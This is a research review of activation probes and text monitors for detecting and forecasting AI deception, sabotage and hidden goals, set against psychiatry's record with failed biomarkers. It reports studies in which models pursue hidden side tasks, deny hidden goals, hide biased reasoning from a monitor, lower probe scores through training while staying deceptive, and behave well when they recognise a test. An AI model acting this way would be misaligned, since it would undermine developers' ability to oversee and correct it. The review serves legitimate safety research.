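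They tested this on five deception data sets and five on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Probes restricted to the role directions usually did better on data sets they had not been trained on, but some did worse on new examples from the data set they were trained on. This makes sense if ordinary probes partly rely on quirks of their training data set, which make them more accurate on that data set but less accurate on others. The test sets were small, with 22 to 201 examples each. Results were broadly similar for a larger model, Llama 3-8B.

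Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other data sets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They found 100 main directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the training data. For each direction, a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values and rated how likely the contrast between them was to hold in other settings. The probe used the 19 best-rated directions.

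| Probe | AUC, insider-trading report | AUC, deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen using labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new setting itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the third row, the researchers used some of the answers from the new setting, so it is not a fair test of transfer. It still shows that the activations contained enough information and that the ordinary probe used the wrong part of it. Choosing directions by their meaning recovered most of the loss in the first column but only a quarter of it in the second. In a third setting, the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.874, so there was little to gain.

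Both studies compare probes with other probes. They show how to build a better probe, but not whether it would beat a text monitor.

### Probes in use on Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into routine use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes classify what the user is asking for and don't predict what the model will do.

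Long prompts caused the worst failures. A simple linear probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose ordinary tokens score −2, and a 100-token request for an attack scores 8 per token. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 3, which would trigger an alarm. If the same request appears among 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost −2, so the probe would miss the request.

Kramár and colleagues fixed this by averaging over windows of 10 tokens and keeping the highest average, which stays at 8 however long the prompt is. But a long prompt contains many windows, and any of them can set off a false alarm. One probe that relied on maximum scores flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The version the researchers selected avoided this problem.

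| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (weights some tokens more than others) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

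The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a probe beat all the language models, but in their results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better than every probe. The margins are small and the uncertainty is large.

The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as another language model, because it uses activations the model has already computed. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and sent the other prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars overlap. A probe can therefore be worth using even when it is slightly less accurate than a text monitor.

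### Can probes beat text monitors at catching sabotage?

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared probes with text monitors on a task closer to what worries AI developers. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a false statement that the model had reason to know was false. Usually the truth was clear from the transcript, as when a model gave a wrong answer and then said "Yes" when asked whether it had answered accurately. The study uses one of the workarounds that Smith and colleagues discuss, which is to detect knowing falsehoods without trying to establish an intention to deceive.

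The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks in two sets of simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probes' scores for each.

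The strongest probe had an AUC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. In BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. AUC averages performance over every possible cutoff, so two monitors with similar AUCs can still differ widely at the cutoffs a developer needs, which produce few false alarms. With false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model.

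This is the best evidence that a probe can add to text monitoring, and the probes were trained on transcripts quite unlike the agents' work. But Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agent's private reasoning and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session) from the text monitors, because future models may not write down their reasoning in a readable form. The system prompt still affects the activations, so the probes had indirect access to information that the text monitors lacked. Some of the strongest commercial models also did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests.

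The agents pursued the side tasks because they were told to, so a high score might partly reflect the instruction, as with Kumar's probes. Nobody yet knows how well these probes would detect an agent that began sabotage unprompted. A model can also mask an internal signal, so a low score does not prove that it is behaving honestly.

In other comparisons, methods that use activations have done worse than methods that don't. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes AuditBench, a test with 56 models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. Tools that only questioned the models and read their replies were better at uncovering these behaviours than tools that examined the models' internals.

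### When the text is identical

A text monitor cannot tell a lie from an honest answer if both use the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues created this situation with eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version might truthfully deny a goal that another version had.

The probes separated true denials from false ones with an AUC of 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers also tried a simpler method without a probe, in which they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the admitting and denying replies. The median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The model's internal state contained information that the transcript lacked, but a probe wasn't needed to access it.

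In one of the eight models, the probe's detection rate depended heavily on context. The model steered its answers to questions about computer hardware towards Bird Labs, a fictional company, when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but behaved normally when the prompt described a free customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials in the enterprise setting, with false alarms on 2% of honest ones, but caught only 2% of false denials in the free setting.

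Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free setting the model takes on a persona that does not "believe" it has the goal, so its denial is not a lie in the sense the probe detects. They may be right, and the probe may be working as designed. But a developer who had tested only the free setting would have had no warning, even though one change to the system prompt would bring out the hidden behaviour.

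### Forecasting the same model's next decision

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting directly in four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The six behaviours to be forecast included refusing a harmful request, obeying an instruction planted in the material the model was working on, and siding with a user who was in the wrong.

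The researchers stopped each model after every sentence of its reasoning and let it finish the response ten times from there. For example, if the model complied with a harmful request in seven of the ten, that point got a label of 0.7. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of the sentence. For each behaviour, they used 100 prompts for training and 100 different ones for testing.

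The probes correctly identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, with accuracy above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. For the three behaviours with free-form answers, the predicted probability was typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. Some of that error comes from the labels, which were based on only ten completions each. If the true probability were 0.5, even a perfect prediction would differ from the label by 0.12 on average.

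The accuracy figures should also be compared with a base rate. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, chose the wealth-seeking answer only 7.7% of the time, so always predicting "no" would usually be right. But in every combination, the probes' errors were smaller than those from always predicting the average, so the activations did carry information about later behaviour.

Kortukov and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened. It detected the behaviour there about as well as the forecasting probe did, but was much worse at predicting it from the earlier reasoning. The gap between the two probes' forecasts narrowed as the model got closer to its answer. A probe's success at detecting a behaviour is therefore not evidence that it can forecast that behaviour, even in the same model.

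The researchers also used the forecasts to change the models' behaviour. At each step, the model produced several possible next sentences, and the researchers kept the one that a slightly more complex probe scored as most or least likely to lead to the behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally chose a short-sighted reward 46.2% of the time. This method lowered the rate to 5.1% or raised it to 88.9%. The effect was sometimes much smaller. Qwen3-14B normally obeyed planted instructions 79.3% of the time, and the method lowered this only to 72.7%.

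This is a stronger test than a correlation, because the researchers used the readings to make choices and the outcomes changed. But they did not compare the probe with a text monitor given the same unfinished reasoning. A text monitor might also predict the decision well, because reasoning often includes explicit discussion of the options.

### Does the reading add anything to the forecast?

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) comes closer to the tests of incremental validity used in psychiatry. Its probe predicted, before the model wrote anything, whether the model would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in a family of physics questions. Combining the predictors that did not use activations gave an AUC of 0.705. Adding the activations raised it to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.

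The probe had an AUC of about 0.760, while a language model that judged the questions from their text did no better than chance (0.480). The best simple predictor was entropy, a measure of the probed model's uncertainty, with an AUC of 0.727. With only 135 families of questions, the difference between entropy and the probe could easily be due to chance.

*Why2Speak* compared probes with a word-frequency classifier trained on the prompt. The probes were only modestly better at predicting whether the model would intervene before it had reasoned, but much better afterwards. However, the classifier's input was still only the prompt, so a monitor that also used the reasoning might have closed much of the gap.

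*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the activations a model will have while it answers, before the answer begins, and then applies behaviour probes to those forecasts. In all four groups of test cases, this worked better than predicting behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, although some gains were small. Both methods use activations, so the comparison does not show whether either would beat a text monitor.

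### Will a reading still apply after more training?

Developers keep training their models, so a useful forecast may have to hold for a later version. One possible tool is the persona vector, a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait. Adding the vector while the model writes makes the trait stronger. Developers might forecast how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) will change a model's character by checking whether the new examples push its activations along the vector for a trait.

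This could work only if the direction keeps representing the same trait during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from early versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and added them to the finished chat model. The vectors still strengthened the same traits, which suggests that at least some directions keep their meaning through a great deal of training. This does not show that a reading along one of these directions predicts how strongly the model will express the trait when no vector is added. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used persona vectors to audit open models, leaves open whether its results transfer to other models or still hold after fine-tuning.

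*Represented but misread* (2026) found a case in which the internal information survived but the behaviour changed. It tested whether two open models, Apertus and OLMo 2, could tell if a human or an AI had written a text. Apertus could do so to some extent before fine-tuning, but performed at chance afterwards.

The researchers then swapped activations between the two versions of Apertus. Giving the fine-tuned version the original version's activations for the text changed nothing, but giving it those for the question that followed restored its ability to tell human and AI writing apart. Fine-tuning had changed how the model used information about the text when it answered. A probe trained on the text's activations could therefore give much the same reading before and after fine-tuning, even though the model's answers had changed.

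## How far does psychiatry's record carry over to AI?

AI probes and psychiatric brain markers use much the same statistics. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a brain-imaging method that trains a classifier on activity across many small points in a scan. Mistakes that inflated results in psychiatry, such as using test patients' data to choose features, can therefore inflate results in AI. Whether probes will also fall short in practice depends on why the psychiatric markers fell short.

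Several works already borrow from medicine to describe AI models. In *Model Medicine*, the physician Jeong (2026) calls for a clinical science of diagnosing and treating them. *M-CARE* (2026) offers a format for case reports and classifies the models' conditions by cause instead of symptom, which psychiatry has rarely managed to do. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, come closest to the present question. They audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in them, but they wanted to know what we can learn about human illness from such machines. None of these works addresses what psychiatry's failed biomarkers imply for probes, so the comparison below is this reference's own.

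### Forecasting from a reference class

A simple way to forecast whether a project will succeed is to look at how often similar past projects, called the reference class, have succeeded. If one in ten did, 10% is a sensible first guess for the next.

Every case belongs to many classes. A deception probe is a kind of biomarker, but it is also monitoring software and a young technology. These classes have different success rates, so an estimate of the probe's chance of success depends on which class is used. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every major interpretation of probability faces a version of this problem, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Doctors face it whenever they make a forecast for one patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, rejects a proposal to avoid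 such difficulties by treating the patient's probability as a degree of belief.

Laplace's rule of succession turns a past record into a forecast:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Before any trials, the rule gives a forecast of 50%. Each success or failure then changes the forecast, but it never reaches 0% or 100%. The table applies the rule to results from earlier sections.

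| What counts as a trial | What counts as success | Record | Forecast for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 57 EEG markers in the 2019 pooled analysis | Routine clinical use | 0 of 57 | 2% |
| The whole EEG research programme | Routine clinical use | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Each of the 81 EEG markers in the same review | A significant result in the original study | 71 of 81 | 87% |
| Each planned replication of those markers with the same drugs and measures | The result holds | 0 of 0 | 50% |
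| ALTO-100, SMART-D and BRIGhTMIND | The main result favours using the marker | 0 of 3 | 20% |

The same research gives forecasts from 2% to 87%, depending on what is being forecast, so anyone quoting psychiatry's record has to specify that. The first row best matches the situation of a developer deciding whether to rely on a probe from a new paper, because most psychiatric markers were at that stage too. A probe that has already worked on outside data and is about to guide real decisions is closer to the last row. The forecast in that row rises from 20% to 43% if PEER's multicentre trial and the genetic trial PRIME Care both count as successes.

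The third row concerns the much easier question of whether the next paper will report a better-than-chance result. It probably will, but a developer learns little from that.

A government or funder may instead want to know whether anyone will ever forecast AI behaviour usefully from internal readings. The second row fits this question best, but its 33% comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption of 50%. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that adapted the rule to forecast when general AI will arrive, considered 50% implausibly high for that purpose. A generalised version lets the forecaster choose the starting chance, f, and gives a forecast of 1 / (1/f + n) after n failures and no successes. With f at 10%, one failed programme gives 9% instead of 33%, while 57 failed markers give 1.5% instead of 1.7%. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does particularly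 badly when success is likely to take a long time and the observation period has been short.

There is also no natural unit for a trial. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a discussion of Open Philanthropy's method, the method's defender notes that counting each day, year or 30-year period as a trial gives very different results.

The first row also treats the 57 markers as independent, which they are not. Researchers often tested several on the same patients, used the same symptom scales and made the same statistical mistakes. If antidepressants help nearly everyone by a similar amount, then every moderator fails for one shared reason. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction:

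effective number of trials = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two markers. If r is 0.1, the 57 markers are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and the forecast rises from 2% to 9%. If r is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 3, and the forecast is 19%. Nobody knows the true value of r, so 2% is best read as the low end of a range.

Psychiatry is also only one possible reference class. A class of all medical markers would include successes such as oestrogen-receptor tests, which help doctors choose a breast cancer drug. AI's own record includes a practical success too. Kramár and colleagues trace probing back to 2016, when it was a way to find out what information a network holds, and Google now uses probes to catch requests for cyberattacks. That success came within about ten years, but these probes detect what a user wants rather than forecast what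 a model will do.

### What researchers expect from interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. In its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to break a model down into components that people can understand, whereas training a probe is much less ambitious.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as a doctor might with MRI. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

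Amodei cited recent progress as evidence. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, combinations of neurons that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. It had also run an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and he acknowledged a gap between finding features and putting them to use.

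MRI is good at finding brain tumours because they are visible on the scan. It has been poor at predicting who will recover on sertraline, where any signal seems to be weak and spread across many regions. Much of the disagreement over Amodei's analogy is about whether an AI's tendency to deceive is easy to locate, like a tumour, or weak and diffuse, like the signal for recovery on sertraline.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott expect something closer to the second. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress them into an explanation a person could grasp without losing the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

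They also point to a decade of disappointing results. One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but its output barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. In the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in another data set it responded to quite different ones. Sparse autoencoders, the technique behind Anthropic's features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and Google DeepMind made them a lower priority in 2025.

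This is another argument from a reference class, and Hendrycks and Hiscott chose its cases because they had produced disappointing results. It also applies less to probes than to mechanistic work, because Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns across many neurons, and many deception probes come from that approach. Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, so its record deserves the same scrutiny.

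*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies a warning from brain imaging to AI. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar experiment on a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. A probe trained on its activations for 300 film reviews still classified reviews as positive or negative with better-than-chance accuracy.

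Correcting for multiple tests would not fix every result of this kind. A random network still carries information about the words in a review, so a probe can detect that the review contained "terrible". The paper recommends comparing a probe on the trained model with the same probe on randomised versions of it. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the 5% level. This control also matters for forecasting, because a probe that does just as well on a random network is detecting information from the prompt, which a text monitor can do too.

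*Go Figure* (2025), a paper on presenting brain images, says the original salmon study argued only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. People often cite the study as proof that fMRI doesn't work. The AI paper likewise proposes better tests and does not conclude that interpretability has failed. It describes AI researchers as better placed than other scientists, because they have full access to the system they study and can easily build control versions.

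Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he gives up that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that the tools make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and that failing to find deception does not prove there is none. He is no more confident in methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and thinks people have demanded more rigour of those methods than of interpretability. His standard for high reliability is strict, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

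A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* reasonably objected that companies train the outputs of their commercial models to sound friendly much more heavily than researchers do with experimental models. Internal readings might therefore have a larger advantage over text in commercial products than in published comparisons.

Nanda still expects interpretability to help as one of several safeguards, because it may catch cases that other methods miss. If a probe and a text monitor each miss 20% of sabotage attempts and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%, but if they miss the same attempts, the second monitor adds nothing. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

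*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some leading developers already use interpretability alongside other tests of alignment, but finds it unclear how much unique practical value the techniques offer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that partial understanding can do harm, because developers might declare a model safe after examining some of its circuits when the dangerous behaviour comes from a part they didn't examine.

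### Causes of failure that carry over

Deception researchers have trouble labelling their examples, much as psychiatric researchers did when they had to define response by a cut-off on a symptom scale. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been concealing its reasons or just have picked up a habit of phrasing. The summaries would look the same in both cases, so nobody can confidently label them as deceptive or honest from the text.

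How researchers produce their examples may also matter. Schulz and Scheuber recount an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock after seeing it, by watching someone else get one, or by being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted when they could see the face clearly, but when it appeared too briefly to notice, the group that had only been told about the shock did not. By the same reasoning, a probe trained on models instructed to deceive could miss deception that a model had learned from rewards.

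This problem is smaller for concrete actions. Evaluators can check a log file to see whether an agent deleted a backup, without having to judge the agent's intent. Forecasts of specific actions should therefore be easier to validate than forecasts of deception.

Many psychiatric markers came from one trial's patients, and some studies let information about the test patients leak into their models. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors, found a comparable overlap between training and test data. One of its four cases concerns forecasts of whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, made before the model writes anything. Of the 969 requests in the published test set, 207 (21%) also occur in the training set. This overlap did not necessarily inflate the forecasts' measured performance as much as duplicated people inflated that of some brain-imaging predictions,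 and the audit reports results separately for the 762 new requests. The audit did not measure the downsides of acting on the alarms, so it does not establish whether the monitors would be useful in practice, the equivalent of clinical utility in psychiatry.

**Distribution shift.** Models of schizophrenia outcomes lost most of their remaining accuracy when researchers tested them on a different trial. Deception probes can do worse than chance on new kinds of examples. Kumar trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on the MASK examples. The AUC was 0.854 for the 4-billion-parameter model but 0.222 for the 27-billion-parameter one, where guessing would give 0.5. Reading activations from the layer best suited to the new examples did not solve the problem.

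AI researchers can repair some failures by adding more varied training data, which is much cheaper than running another clinical trial. But they have to know what kind of variety will matter, and they cannot safely collect data in advance on the case that worries them most, a highly capable model with a real opportunity to do harm.

**Rare outcomes.** About half of depressed patients respond to treatment in many studies, whereas serious sabotage by an AI agent may be very rare. If sabotage occurs in 1 of every 10,000 steps, nearly all the alarms from a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate will be false. The probe's detection rate would also be hard to measure, because measuring a rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points takes roughly 100 real cases. To find that many, researchers would need about a million steps and a reliable way to recognise sabotage.

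**Studies have tested few independent models.** A hundred thousand transcripts from one model can show very precisely how well a probe works on that model but may give little evidence about other models, just as a hundred thousand EEG recordings from one patient may give little evidence about other patients. Kumar tested four models, all from Google's Gemma 3 family. In the hidden-goal experiment on Qwen, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.8 for seven of eight model versions. Even if those versions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such models on which the probe works that well would run from about 47% to nearly 100%. All eight came from one base model, so the real uncertainty is greater.

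The number of models matters less to a developer who wants to monitor only one fixed model. That developer needs a varied sample of the model's own runs, and can collect many of them.

### Causes that carry over weakly or not at all

An EEG or fMRI scan gives a noisy, indirect view of the brain, but a developer can read every activation in a model. The same model also gives the same activations for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. In the earlier example of an unreliable scan, a true correlation of 0.5 shrank to 0.28. With a perfectly reliable reading, it would shrink only to 0.45.

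But the reading is repeatable only for identical text. If the user rephrases the request, the activations change, and a probe's score may change even though the model's intentions, if it has any, do not. Testing a probe on many versions of the same situation is therefore the AI equivalent of scanning a patient twice.

AI researchers can also observe how the same model behaves under different conditions. They can start identical copies from the same point and change one thing, whereas psychiatrists cannot see how one patient would do on both sertraline and placebo over the same eight weeks. Schulz and Scheuber use this comparison between copies as their basic standard for showing that an experience changed a machine. Because a model's output is partly random, researchers need to run each copy repeatedly.

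Researchers can also measure how predictable a model's behaviour is by running it repeatedly from the same point. Suppose a model restarted 100 times sabotages its task 30 times. All 100 runs began with the same activations, so a reading taken at that point could at best forecast a chance of about 30%. Psychiatrists do not know the corresponding limit for a patient, and still disagree about whether the benefits of antidepressants vary enough between patients to be worth predicting.

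Psychiatrists can rarely change one brain process on its own to see whether it affects recovery, but AI researchers can edit a model's activations directly. When Anthropic amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such experiments can show that a pattern influences behaviour, but a negative result does not prove that a component is irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which researchers disabled a component and the behaviour stayed the same because another pathway compensated.

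Samples are also much easier to collect in AI research. Hollinsworth and colleagues had about 550 times as many transcripts as EMBARC had patients. With samples that large, the chance errors that produced so many spectacular results in small psychiatric studies almost disappear. But a large sample doesn't correct bad labels or make up for situations missing from the data.

Finally, a developer often needs less from a marker than a psychiatrist does. A psychiatrist needs a moderator to choose a drug. A developer deciding when to pause an agent and check its work can use a purely prognostic marker, provided that it improves on a text monitor's forecast. The developer needs a moderator only when choosing between remedies, such as retraining the model or restricting its tools.

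### Retraining and models that recognise a test

Developers change a model's internals whenever they update it, so a test validated on the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. Patients also change over time, but clinics do not redesign their brains after validating a test. Developers can keep an exact copy of the old model, which helps because they can compare the two versions.

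Using a probe during training creates a further problem, because a model penalised for high deception scores may learn to lower them without becoming more honest. Kumar cites an experiment in which such training reduced a probe's scores to chance while the model's outputs remained deceptive. The experimenters did not test whether a new probe, trained on the altered model, could detect the deception. Depressed patients have no reason to adapt to an EEG marker and no comparable way to do so.

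Models can also recognise that they are being tested, according to Nanda's essay. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a probe trained on its test behaviour will have no bad cases to learn from. A probe validated under those conditions could fail in real use even if nobody had updated the model.

Schulz and Scheuber explain that neuropsychologists sometimes give a memory test with two possible answers to each question, because a score far below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 such questions, someone guessing will get 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time. The same check could expose an AI model that fails on purpose, but not one that keeps its score near 50.

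Researchers have begun to test whether internal readings reveal this kind of awareness when a model doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to have it. The experiments use readings from eleven points between the user's message and the response to forecast whether the model will produce a particular marker. For the linear probes, the comparison includes 12 neutral directions whose layer was chosen in the same way, a safeguard that few psychiatric studies had. For two other methods, the paper plots the five readings with the best median results under the same system prompt, so the plotted results are probably somewhat optimistic. Awareness that develops during ordinary training might also look different inside a model from awareness that researchers put there.

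Developers may be able to deal with this problem without predicting a model's behaviour. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply adjusting the activations worked better than more complex methods. If such an adjustment makes a model treat a test as real use, developers can observe what it does instead of predicting it. They would still have to check that the adjustment had not changed the behaviour they wanted to observe.
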